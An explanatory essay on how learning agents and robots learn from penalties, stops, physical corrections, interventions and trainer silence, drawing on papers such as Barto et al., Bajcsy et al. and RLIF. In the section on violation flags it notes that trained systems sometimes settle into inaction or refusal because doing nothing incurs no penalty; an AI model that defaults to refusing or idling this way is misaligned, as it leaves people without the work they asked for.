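In an endless task, shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change the best policy, but it can greatly change how long an agent takes to find it. Many agents estimate the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, which is called a *Q-value*. They usually take the action with the highest estimate and correct that estimate afterwards. Designers often start the estimates at 0.

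In the kitchen with eight places, a robot that gets −1 for each wrong place lowers its estimate for that place below 0. Untried places are still at 0, so it tries one of those next. This is elimination again, and the robot makes three and a half mistakes on average. If the owner instead gives +1 for the low shelf and no feedback on mistakes, a failed place keeps its estimate of 0, the same as an untried one. The best policy is the same under both schemes, but under the second, a robot that breaks ties at random makes seven mistakes on average, and there is no limit to how many it might make.

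The gap becomes very large when success takes many correct steps in a row. Suppose an entrance hall is followed by 20 rooms. Each room has two doors, one leading onwards and the other back to the hall, and the last correct door leads outside. If the agent receives a reward only when it gets out, all its estimates stay at 0 until then, and it wanders at random. It will need 3 × 2²⁰ − 2 moves on average, or more than three million.

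With a penalty of 1 per move and no discounting, an agent that always takes the door with the highest estimate needs at most 671 moves to get outside. Suppose that after each move the agent sets the estimate for the door it used to −1 plus the best estimate in the room it has entered. By the time it gets outside, the sum of its estimates has fallen by exactly 1 per move. But the estimate for a door can never fall below minus the true length of the shortest way out through that door. Those lengths add up to 671 over all the doors in the building, so the sum can't fall by more than 671, and the agent can't make more than 671 moves.

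Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, established this contrast in general. Earlier work had concluded that an agent without prior knowledge needs at least exponential time to find a goal, even when actions have predictable effects, unless designers add something to the learning method. Koenig and Simmons proved that a penalty for each action is enough to make the problem tractable. They also derived tight bounds, which depend on the properties of the state space, for Watkins' Q-learning and Heger's Q̂-learning, and showed that an agent can do better if it learns what its actions do or knows the layout beforehand.

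Research has found that changing an agent's starting estimates works as well as penalising its actions, so the effect is not unique to penalties. It depends on outcomes being worse than the agent estimated, which a designer can arrange by lowering the rewards or raising the starting estimates.

Sun and colleagues applied this to agents that compute Q-values with a neural network. Adding −0.5 to every reward with γ = 0.99 lowers every true value by 50, so a network that starts near 0 behaves like one that starts 50 points too high on the original rewards. In a maze with a single reward of +1 at the exit, an agent with a negative shift learned much faster than one without it, and also beat a standard method that counts how often the agent has tried each action. A shift of −0.5 also improved a standard deep Q-learning agent on five harder tasks (a classic car-on-a-hill problem and four navigation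 puzzles).

An experiment with artificial curiosity in the same paper shows the opposite effect. One well-known method gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar situations. Everything is unfamiliar at the start, so the bonus is positive everywhere and acts as a positive shift. Sun and colleagues found that the Q-learning agent did worse with the bonus than without it on all five tasks. The bonus helped when they subtracted a constant so that it was never above zero. They describe a chicken-and-egg problem, in which the agent receives a bonus for a new action only after trying it. Inflated value estimates, in contrast, lead it to try the action in the first place.

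In *offline* learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions for itself. A preference for untried actions is harmful here, because if the agent overrates an action that the recordings never show, nothing corrects the mistake. Sun and colleagues found that a positive shift improved performance in this setting and a negative shift made it worse. They also trained an agent using three value networks, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random for each update of its policy. This agent outperformed the unmodified algorithm on all five simulated walking and running tasks.

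Their paper offers no theory for choosing the size of the shift. Its argument that the best policy stays the same relies on the formula for endless tasks. In a maze that ends at the exit, a negative shift makes the agent curious but also puts it under time pressure. The two effects happen to favor the same behavior there, but might not if the maze had a pit.

### Balancing a pole

*Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) reports the best-known success of learning from failure alone. In its simulated experiment, a pole is hinged to a cart that runs along a short track. The learner has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force at every step. It observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but has no model of how the pushes affect them.

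The learner gets very little feedback. *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (Anderson, 1987), a follow-up by one of the three, defines the signal as −1 if the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical or the cart passes 2.4 metres from the centre, and 0 otherwise. After a failure the learner starts again. It gets no signal for keeping the pole nearly upright, and nothing indicates which of its earlier pushes was the mistake.

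An older program, BOXES, had learned the task from failures. The University of New South Wales page *BOXES* credits the algorithm to Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers (1968) and calls it one of the first examples of reinforcement learning. BOXES divides the possible situations into boxes and, in each box, picks the push that has led to the longest average time before failure. When the pole falls, the program marks down its recent choices, and the last ones most. This is a sensible guess about which choices caused the fall, but the program learns nothing between falls.

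Barto and colleagues used two components. The first, the *associative search element*, chooses the pushes. It has a weight for each box, adds some random noise and pushes in the direction that results. The second, the *adaptive critic element*, learns to predict failure. For each situation it estimates the discounted penalty to come, which is close to −1 just before a fall and close to 0 when a fall is a long way off. After each push, the critic passes on an internal signal,

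internal signal = r + γ × (new prediction) − (old prediction),

where r is the raw failure signal. Say that γ = 0.9 and the critic expects a fall in 10 steps, which gives a prediction of −0.387. The learner pushes left, and the critic now expects a fall in 20 steps, with a prediction of −0.135. The pole hasn't fallen, so r is 0, and the internal signal is 0.9 × (−0.135) + 0.387, or about +0.27. The learner therefore becomes more likely to push left in that situation. A signal that is never above zero has produced an encouragement, and it has done so at once, without waiting for the next fall.

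Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal report in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection* that BOXES could balance the pole for 72,000 time steps after 600 trials, while the system with the critic balanced it for more than 60,000 before the end of its 100th trial. These figures come from separate experiments, so they support only a rough comparison. Rosen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in their own simulations, with 10 runs of 100 trials for each method. By the end, the search element alone, which like BOXES learns only when the pole falls, balanced it for an average of 1,578 steps. With the critic, the average was 131,297 steps, about 83 times as long, although both versions received the same −1 for the same kind of event.

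Rosen and colleagues then added a reward. Whenever the system returned to a situation it had already visited in the same trial, they reinforced the push it had made there. With a larger reward for quicker returns, the average rose to 400,736 steps. This reward adds positive information that the failure signal doesn't contain, namely that returning to earlier situations is good. That is true for balancing a pole, but cycling was the whole problem for the imitators in the three-state world. Rosen and colleagues suggest that tasks with a destination might call for penalties on cycles instead.

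The early systems also depended on people to choose the boxes. Anderson's follow-up replaced the boxes with a neural network that had to develop its own way of grouping situations. Over 10 runs of 500,000 steps each, pushing at random kept the pole up for about 12 steps at a time, and a one-layer network managed only about 16. A two-layer network reached an average of 120,000 steps by the end, after about 8,000 failures per run, which used only computing time because the pole was simulated.

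The network learned more than how to keep the pole from falling. Near the right end of the track, it balanced the pole slightly to the left of vertical, which led to more pushes to the left and brought the cart back towards the middle. Anderson had given no reward for being in the middle. The behaviour follows from the penalty at the two ends, because the middle is far from both. An agent can therefore learn intermediate aims from penalties alone, if those aims help it avoid the penalties.

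The experiment worked because "not fallen" was nearly the whole goal. Anderson writes that the task has no unique solution and that any path that stays out of the forbidden regions is acceptable. A pole that sways between −11 and 11 degrees avoids the penalty just as well as one that stands still. If the experimenters had wanted a still pole, or a cart that parks 1 metre left of the centre, the same −1 would have taught the learner to balance but not to do either of these things. Anderson notes that a designer could express such a preference by setting the reward to 1 when the pole is close to vertical.

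The design had no penalty per step. If each step had also carried a one-point penalty, the best policy would have been to drop the pole immediately. The learner also discounted future penalties. Without discounting, a fall after 12 steps and a fall after a million would both have been worth −1, so a learner that couldn't yet balance the pole forever would have gained nothing from a longer run.

### When a violation flag is the only signal

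Apart from its timing, the pole's failure signal is a pure violation flag. Two formulas show how it differs from a graded penalty. Let L(x) ≥ 0 measure how bad outcome x is, and let W be the set of outcomes that count as violations.

Graded penalty: r(x) = −L(x)

Violation flag: r(x) = −1 if x is in W, and 0 otherwise

With the flag, a policy's value is minus the expected number of violations, with later ones discounted. This value can't exceed 0, and every policy that never enters W reaches 0. All such policies are therefore equally good, and further training on the same signal won't separate them. With the graded penalty, two policies tie only if their penalties add up to the same total.

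The number of tied policies grows quickly. Suppose the household robot puts away ten kinds of object and the owner tolerates five of the eight places for each. The robot can then arrange the ten kinds in 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, ways without drawing a "no". If the owner has one favourite place for each kind, she wants only one of those arrangements.

The robot also stops exploring sooner under the flag, because penalties drive exploration only while an agent keeps receiving them. Under the graded scheme from the first section, even the low shelf carries a penalty of 1 point, and the stove carries 8. If the robot's estimates start at 0, every place turns out worse than estimated, so the robot tries all eight before settling on the low shelf. Under the flag, the first tolerated place it tries keeps its estimate of 0. No untried place has a higher estimate, so a robot that switches only for a higher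 estimate stays there.

Even when violations are unavoidable, the flag gives a ranking that the owner might not agree with. Suppose the robot must either put one cup on the stove or leave two on the drying rack, and the owner objects to both places. Under the flag, the stove ranks better because it involves one violation rather than two. But on the graded scale, the cup on the stove has a penalty of 8, while the two cups on the rack have a total penalty of 4.

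The robot's choice among policies that trigger no flag depends on its prior, which here includes its starting estimates and its rule for breaking ties. If keeping the cup in its gripper triggers no flag, that policy is also worth 0, the highest possible value. Trained systems sometimes settle into this kind of inaction or refusal. The pole-balancer couldn't do so because it had to push at every step, and under a careless policy the pole fell and brought a penalty within about a dozen steps.

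## Corrections, stops and failed demonstrations

An owner standing beside the household robot can correct its mistakes as well as flag them. If the arm carries her cup too high above the table, she can push the arm down, which also shows the robot a better movement.

Robots traditionally treated a person's push as a disturbance. Under *impedance control*, a standard method, the arm yields like a spring and returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go, so she has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people usually push a robot on purpose, so the push is evidence about what goal the robot should pursue.

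### How a push changes the robot's weights

Their robot scores a path by its *features*, measurable aspects such as the height of the cup or its distance from a person. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The designers supply the features, and the robot has to learn the weights. The paper derives its rule in terms of rewards, but the procedure is easier to follow in terms of costs, where a higher weight makes the robot avoid the feature more strongly.

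1. The robot plans the cheapest path under its current weights. The weight on height starts at 0, and the path carries the cup 5 units above the table.
2. The owner presses the arm down, and it gives way.
3. The robot estimates the path she has in mind. Her force acts at one moment, but the robot bends the neighbouring parts of the path along with it, so that the whole movement stays smooth. The deformed path carries the cup at a height of 3.
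4. The robot subtracts the planned path's features from those of the deformed path. For height, the difference is 3 − 5 = −2.
5. It multiplies the difference by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the cost weight. The new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.2. The robot then plans the rest of the movement again.

The new path may not match the one the owner pushed towards, because the arm balances height against other costs. Suppose the arm moves most easily at a height of 5, and any other height h costs an extra 0.1 × (h − 5)². With a weight w on height, the total cost is wh + 0.1(h − 5)², which is lowest at h = 5 − 5w. A weight of 0.2 therefore brings the cup down to 4. If the owner presses it to 3 again, the difference is −1, the weight rises to 0.3 and the next path runs at 3.5. Each further push to 3 halves the remaining gap to that height, and the weight approaches 0.4.

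The step size expresses how firmly the robot holds on to its prior. In terms of rewards, with d as the feature difference and θ₀ as the starting weight, the robot picks the weight θ that maximises

θd − (θ − θ₀)²/(2α).

The first term measures how well the weight explains the push, and the second penalises departure from the starting weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + αd, which is the rule in step 5 with the sign reversed. A robot with a small α needs many pushes to change its estimate.

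Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints and ten people, all with technical backgrounds. The arm began with a wrong objective, so it tilted a cup, lifted it too high or carried it over a laptop. Each participant corrected both an arm that learned from their pushes and one that only yielded to them. With the learning arm, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the movements came closer to the desired ones. They rated how well the robot had understood them at 5.1 out of 7 on average for the learning arm and 1.7 for the other, though they found the learning arm no easier to predict.

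The experiment made the inference fairly easy. The researchers chose the objective and showed it to participants beforehand. They also gave the robot only two features for each task, its speed and the feature that needed correcting, so a push could be misinterpreted in few ways.

Outside such a test, a push may change several features at once. Someone who lowers a cup by 2 units may also accidentally tilt it by 1. The robot then raises the cost weight on height by 0.2 and lowers the one on tilt by 0.1, so it learns to prefer a tilted cup. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, reduced this unintended learning by updating only the feature that the person most likely meant to correct. A person who wants to change two features therefore has to push more than once. They also explain why a robot should learn weights instead of memorising the deformed path.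 If someone pushes it closer to one table, a robot that learns weights will also move closer to a second table.

### Feedback as a choice among options

If the owner had pressed the emergency stop instead of pushing the cup down, the robot would have learned only that stopping was better than continuing, and nothing about the cup's height.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe pushes, stops and many other kinds of feedback with a single model. They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody has listed the options. People tend to choose options that lead to better robot behaviour, but they make mistakes. The probability that a person chooses option c is

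P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and her feedback carries no information. As β grows without limit she never errs, and each choice becomes a strict constraint on the reward, like the "no" that removed a place from the kitchen robot's list.

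| Feedback | Options | What the chosen option stands for | What the alternative stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Every displacement of the arm at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position | The planned path, bent through other positions |
| Stop | Stop, or do nothing | The path so far, then staying in place | The planned path |
| Punishment | −1 or +1 | The path the person expected | The path the robot took |

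The robot can use the formula in reverse to infer the owner's goal. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to each of two goals, carrying the cup low and keeping it away from the laptop. Let β = 1, and let halting be 2 points better than continuing under either goal. The owner then presses stop with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, whichever goal she has, so a stop leaves both goals at 50%.

Now suppose she can push the arm down, up, towards the laptop or away from it. The direction that serves her goal is worth 2 points and the others are worth 0. If she wants the cup low, the probability that she pushes down is 71%. If she is worried about the laptop, the probability that she pushes down is only about 10%. One push down raises the probability that she wants the cup low from 50% to 88%.

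A stop can also mislead the robot. Suppose five steps remain and the planned path lowers the cup to the table through heights of 5, 5, 4, 2 and 0, which total 16. A halted arm would hold the cup at 5 for all five steps, for a total of 25. If height is the only feature, the robot will take the stop as evidence that height is good, although the owner pressed the button because the cup was too high. She only wanted the arm to halt for a moment, but the model treats the stop as a choice to leave it there until time runs out.

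A punishment raises a different problem, because the robot has to know what the person expected. Jeon and colleagues define a punishment (−1) relative to that expectation because people judge a robot against what they thought it would do. A −1 then means that the expected path is better than the one the robot took, but the robot may never have seen the expected path.

The model can learn more from feedback by considering what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues use the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. But someone who wanted a motionless robot would probably have asked for one, so the robot can infer that the person wants it to go somewhere. This partly solves the problem of policies that avoid every flag by doing nothing, but it only works if the person could have given other instructions, which someone with only a stop button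 cannot do.

They apply the same reasoning to the choice between kinds of feedback. If the owner pressed stop when she could have pushed the robot, it can infer that a stop suited her goal better than any push would have, perhaps because the whole errand was a mistake. But she may just have been standing closer to the button, and the inference also depends on how accurately the robot lists what she could have done.

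### Learning from slight improvements

A person can correct a robot without showing it the best path. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies systems whose users return a slightly better version of what they received. For example, a search engine presents a ranking, and the user's clicks imply another ranking with the clicked results at the top. The system adds the features of the user's version to its weights and subtracts the features of its own. This is essentially the update rule for a push, and Bajcsy and colleagues note the similarity, although they derived their rule from noisily rational choice.

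The theory measures the system's performance by its average *regret*, which is how much worse its results are for the user than the best possible results. Let α now be the share of the possible improvement that the user supplies. If the best ranking would be 10 points better than the one on the screen and the user's version is 1 point better, α is 0.1. When every correction achieves at least this share, the average regret after T rounds is at most

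2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T),

where R limits the size of the features and ‖w\*‖ is the size of the user's true weights. An extra term covers corrections that fall short of the share.

If R‖w\*‖ = 1, a user who always returns the best version guarantees an average regret below 0.1 after about 400 rounds. Slight improvements are enough in the long run, but if the user makes only a tenth of the possible improvement each time (α = 0.1), the same guarantee takes about 40,000 rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

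In the proof, the system presents whatever its weights rank highest, so the user's correction never scores better under those weights. The updates therefore partly offset one another, and the weights grow no faster than √T. But each real improvement moves the weights a definite amount towards the user's true ones. If large improvements kept arriving in every round, the weights would grow in proportion to T, which the √T limit rules out.

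This guarantee means that the system's results become nearly as good as the best ones for the situations it meets, but not that its weights approach the user's. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) fits coactive learning into a more general method for robots and obtains the same worst-case rate.

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether real users supply improvements, using data from 16 students who answered questions with a search engine. According to human assessors, moving the clicked results to the top improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%. A bare "no" would have been useless to this algorithm, because it includes no second version whose features the algorithm could add.

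### Interventions as penalties

Methods that learn from pushes need a list of features. According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot that learns from several kinds of human feedback needs either prior information about the task or reinforcement learning. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning and treated each intervention as a penalty. The robot receives −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step.

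Their reason is that people often find it easier to detect a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver might slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies her will learn to brake hard at the last moment, while one that learns to avoid her interventions will try to stay out of such situations.

The main comparison was with DAgger, a family of methods that copy the expert's corrective actions. In the simulated tasks, a robotic hand had to turn a pen, and two-legged and one-legged robots had to move forward. A weak policy supplied the simulated expert's actions. A separate and often much better judge decided when to intervene, usually when the weak policy's action looked better than the learner's. The table gives results for the weakest experts. Scores are success rates for the pen, and percentages of a reference expert's score for the other two tasks.

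| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF, judged interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger, which copies the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged robot | About 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged robot | About 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The learner far surpassed the expert that was correcting it, because the timing of the corrections reflected the knowledge of the judge that decided when to intervene. When Luo and colleagues used worse judges but kept the same weak expert to supply the actions, the two-legged robot's score fell from 103 to 67 and then to 34. The method therefore depends on a person who can recognise poor performance, even if they perform the task poorly themselves.

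The reward in RLIF is purely negative, but the learner also has other sources of information. After an intervention, the expert may take over for a few steps, which are added to the training data. The learner doesn't copy these steps, but they show it actions it might never have tried, mostly with a reward of 0, the highest available. Training also begins with recordings of the task, in which every step has a reward of 0. The simulated two-legged robot starts with 10 expert recordings, and the other two learners start with 50 each.

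The one-legged robot scored 75 even when interventions were timed at random. Randomly timed penalties contain no information about the goal, so the robot must have learned it from something else. A likely explanation is that the penalties fell only on the robot's new attempts and not on the expert recordings, which made expert behaviour look better by comparison. The scores varied widely between runs, and random timing did much worse on the other two tasks. Still, the RLIF experiments can't show whether a robot can learn a goal from interventions alone. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier navigation system by Kahn and colleagues that comes closer to learning from stops alone. It learns to predict where a person will halt the robot, and avoids those places.

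Even with a perfect judge, penalties cannot distinguish between some policies. If the person intervenes only when an action is worse than her preferred one by more than δ, the tolerated losses can add up to δ/(1 − γ) in the paper's analysis, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 points per action allows a total loss of 10 points that no intervention will correct. In a small grid world, RLIF learned the right route from start to goal but did not recover the reward, and its estimates of the squares' values differed from the true values.

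Luo and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm, with a human operator who took control through a 3D mouse. Starting from five imperfect recordings and after about 20 minutes of training, the arm inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time.

### Rewards return in later systems

Real operators are less consistent than simulated judges. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. For both operators, the timing of more than half of the interventions varied by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, it varied by more than 3.3 seconds in 13% of cases. Luo and colleagues' arm made ten decisions a second, so even a difference of a third of a second could put the −1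 about three actions away from the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues have the robot estimate the whole range of totals that may follow an action, not just the average, and pick the action whose bad outcomes are least bad. They report a success rate 22% higher than RLIF's. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the intervention, with smaller shares for earlier steps because it is less clear that they were to blame. If the penalty starts at 1 and halves with each step, the last three steps receive −1, −0.5 and −0.25, counting back from the intervention.

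Both systems also reward success. Zhang and colleagues give +10 for a completed task, so the robot no longer has to learn the goal from the −1. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also gives 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step, and uses the person's actions where they are reliable. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions as reference signals that directly shape each policy update. Interventions may help such robots learn faster or more safely, but the robots' success is not evidence that penalties alone can teach a task.

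To reduce the number of interventions people have to make, *UniIntervene* (2026) adds an automated agent that intervenes. On five real tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a memory module, it raised the average success rate by 8.6% and cut human interventions by 57%, compared with an earlier system that relied on human corrections. How well the agent recognises failure limits the information in its interventions.

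### Failed demonstrations

A failed demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task badly, such as carrying a cup across the kitchen and spilling it. It contains much more detail than a stop, but most of what the person did may have been right. They may have picked up the correct cup, taken a sensible route and headed for the low shelf. The label "failed" doesn't show whether the speed, the tilt or the grip caused the spill.

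*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) combined failed demonstrations with successful ones. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from examples of behaviour. The paper extends a standard method that looks for a policy whose average features match those of the successful demonstrations. The extended version also tries to make the policy's features differ from those of the failures.

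Suppose people carry the cup at a speed of 2 in both successes and failures, but with a tilt of 0 in the successes and 3 in the failures. A learner that compares the two would attribute the failures to tilt. Without the successes, a robot could differ from the failures by carrying the cup level, racing across the kitchen with it or never picking it up. In tests on simulated and real-robot data, adding failures helped most when there were few successes, but the failures didn't replace the successes.

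### Inferring constraints from good behaviour

A robot can also learn what is forbidden by observing what competent people avoid. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2020) start with a known task reward and infer the prohibitions that best explain the recorded behaviour.

Suppose the shortest way to the shelf crosses a carpet, and a person who cared only about speed would take it with probability 0.8. In five recordings, the owner walks around the carpet every time. Without a prohibition, the probability of this is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the carpet is off limits and only the detour remains, the probability is 100%, so the prohibition makes the recordings 3,125 times as likely.

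If a prohibition rules out behaviour that would otherwise have a total probability of p, each recording that respects it becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. The algorithm adds the prohibition that most increases the likelihood of the recordings, then repeats the search. A prohibition on something that nobody would have done anyway leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the algorithm does not add it.

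The 0.8 in this example depends on the robot knowing that the owner wants to get to the shelf quickly. Otherwise, it could explain the five detours equally well by supposing that she likes the other side of the room. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to more complex, continuous tasks and showed that the learned constraints can transfer to agents with different bodies or rewards. They also assume that the task reward is known, so these methods learn what is forbidden only after someone has supplied the goal.

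Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose an exception in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*. Their framework, for systems that act through text, learns a reward and constraints together from positive and negative demonstrations, so it does not need a known reward but does need examples of good behaviour to learn one. In a text game, the negative example might be a player who drinks poison and the positive one a player who picks up a key. They report fewer violations in a small navigation test when the danger zones moved.

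### Reasons the robot cannot represent

A correction can teach the wrong lesson if the robot has no feature that represents the person's reason for it. Suppose the owner wants the cup kept away from her laptop, but the robot's only feature is the cup's height. She pushes the arm sideways, and each push happens to lower the cup by 0.5 units. The robot ignores the sideways movement and adds 0.05 to its cost weight on height. After ten pushes, the weight is 0.5 and the cup travels at half its original height, still directly over the laptop.

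Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) analysed this failure in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They point out that tracking uncertainty about the weights isn't enough, because the robot then only compares sets of weights with one another and never checks whether any of them explains the feedback well. They therefore have the robot estimate β, the reliability of the person's choices, from the feedback itself. If no set of weights makes a push look sensible, the estimate of β falls, and the robot learns less from that push.

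In the earlier example with four possible pushes, suppose the robot knows only about height and the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop. If she cared about height and β were 1, the probability of this push would be about 10%, whether she wanted the cup higher or lower. If she pushed at random, it would be 25%. Three such pushes are therefore about 17 times as likely if she is pushing at random as if she cares about height. For real pushes, Bobu and colleagues compare the person's effort with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A hard sideways shove that barely lowers the cup takes far more effort than lowering it that much requires, so a concern with height explains it poorly.

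A low β protects the robot from learning the wrong goal, but it doesn't identify the right one. The robot also can't tell from a low β whether the person is careless or is careful but has a reason its model doesn't include. It begins to discount the person's feedback in either case, which is frustrating for someone who has consistently been pushing it away from her laptop.

The robot then needs a new feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help when its features can't explain a correction. The person guides the arm from positions where the missing feature is strong to positions where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the feature from these movements and adds it to its list. The correction shows that a feature is missing, but the person has to provide positive information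 to teach it.

RLIF and its successors learn directly from camera images instead of a short list of features, so they could in principle connect an intervention with anything visible, including a laptop. They may still miss reasons that the cameras don't show, such as a hot stove. They also lose a useful warning that the real reason is missing from their data, because a large network can fit many accidental patterns in the images and may find an explanation for the intervention anyway.

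## How people punish, and what their silence means

A robot can get information even when its owner neither pushes it nor stops it. Suppose she never praises, never objects to a right action, and objects to 70% of wrong ones. The robot puts a cup on the table, with even odds that this is right, and she says nothing. Silence was certain if the table is right and had a probability of 30% if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

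P(right | silence) = 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.77.

If the robot uses the table again and she is silent again, the probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.3²), or 0.92. With eight equally likely places, the probability would start at 0.125 and reach 0.84 after three silences. The robot can therefore use silence as evidence for a particular place, instead of relying only on a "no" as evidence against one.

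The strength of this evidence depends on the owner's habits. If she objects to only 10% of mistakes, one silence raises the probability that an action was right from 0.5 to 0.53, and the robot needs 23 silences to reach 0.92. If a chatbot's users press the thumbs-down button for under 1% of bad answers, one silence raises the probability that an answer was good from 0.5 to about 0.503. If the owner instead praises 90% of right actions and ignores wrong ones, her silence is evidence that the action was wrong, and it lowers the probability that the action was right from 0.5 to 0.09.

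Repeated silences keep adding evidence only if the owner had a new chance to object each time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she has been away all week. Then even if the table is the wrong place, there is at least a 20% chance that the robot hears no objection, however many times it tries the table. The probability that the table is right therefore can't rise above 1/1.2, or 0.83. Even then, her silence shows only that she tolerates the table, not that she prefers it.

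### Inferring a trainer's habits

The robot in these examples knows how often its owner objects. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) developed an algorithm that can infer this rate during training. Their model describes a trainer with three probabilities. She misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent about an action she considers right with probability μ+, and stays silent about one she considers wrong with probability μ−. The owner who objects to 70% of mistakes has ε = 0, μ+ = 1 and μ− = 0.3.

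They sort trainers into four strategies, according to whether the trainer responds to each kind of action more than half the time. The last two columns show the number of training sessions in their online studies, one column for volunteers and the other for paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

| Strategy | Right action | Wrong action | Silence suggests | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
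| Balanced | Praise | Punishment | Little | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Praise | Silence | Wrong | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | Right | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | Little | 3 | 10 |

Their first algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), keeps a probability for each action in each situation. After every response or silence, it multiplies each probability by how likely that response would be if the action were the right one, then rescales. With ε = 0.05, praise multiplies the odds on the chosen action by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a punishment divides them by 19. Silence multiplies them by

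((1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−) / (εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−).

For a punishment-focused trainer with μ+ = 0.9 and μ− = 0.1, this factor is 6.1. For a reward-focused trainer with the two values swapped, silence divides the odds by 6.1. For a balanced trainer the factor is 1, so silence doesn't change the odds.

SABL needs to know the strategy beforehand. The second algorithm, I-SABL, works it out from situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right. If the trainer has often been silent about right actions there and seldom about wrong ones, her silence elsewhere probably means approval. I-SABL considers all possible values of μ+ and μ−, weights them by how well they fit the history, and picks the action with the highest score in each situation:

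α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences.

The weight α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than not. The weight β is positive if silence seems more common after right actions, and negative if it seems more common after wrong ones. The new choices change the estimate of the trainer's habits, so the algorithm recomputes both weights and chooses again until its choices stop changing.

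### Tests with people and simulated trainers

The volunteers in these studies trained an on-screen dog to chase away rats, which approached from 12 points around the edge of the screen. They could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two algorithms that counted praise as +1 and punishment as −1 and chose the action with the highest average. One of these ignored silence, and the other counted it as 0. SABL learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two. SABL also ignored silence, because it assumed a balanced trainer, so its advantage came from treating the feedback as evidence about which action was right.

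A second study does show the value of silence. I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. But most of the sessions were reward-focused, so silence usually meant "wrong". The study was also small, with 43 users, of whom 26 finished training at least one dog.

Only simulated trainers provided a good test of the case where silence means "right". The learner had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to a goal that only the trainer knew. The 48 possible goals and four possible rules about obstacles made 192 candidate policies. The table shows the averages for a punishment-focused trainer.

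| What the learner assumed about the trainer | Steps to identify the policy | Explicit responses |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment-focused (correct) | 51 | 11 |
| Nothing (I-SABL) | 76 | 15 |
| Balanced | 191 | 37 |
| Reward-focused | Failed in most runs | – |

Identifying one of 192 candidates takes 7.6 bits of information. The learner that correctly assumed the trainer's strategy needed 11 responses, while learners that faced a balanced trainer needed at least 39. The learner that assumed the opposite strategy failed because it took silence after a correct step to mean the step was wrong.

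These results come close to showing that a learner can identify a goal from punishment and silence alone, but the conditions were favourable. The true policy was among those the learner was considering, the trainer behaved exactly as the model assumes, and she still praised about one correct step in ten.

### People prefer to praise

Few people teach the way the kitchen owner does. Only 10 of the 746 training sessions counted above were punishment-focused. The trainers always had a reward button as well, so the figure shows what people prefer when they have a choice, which someone with only an emergency stop does not have.

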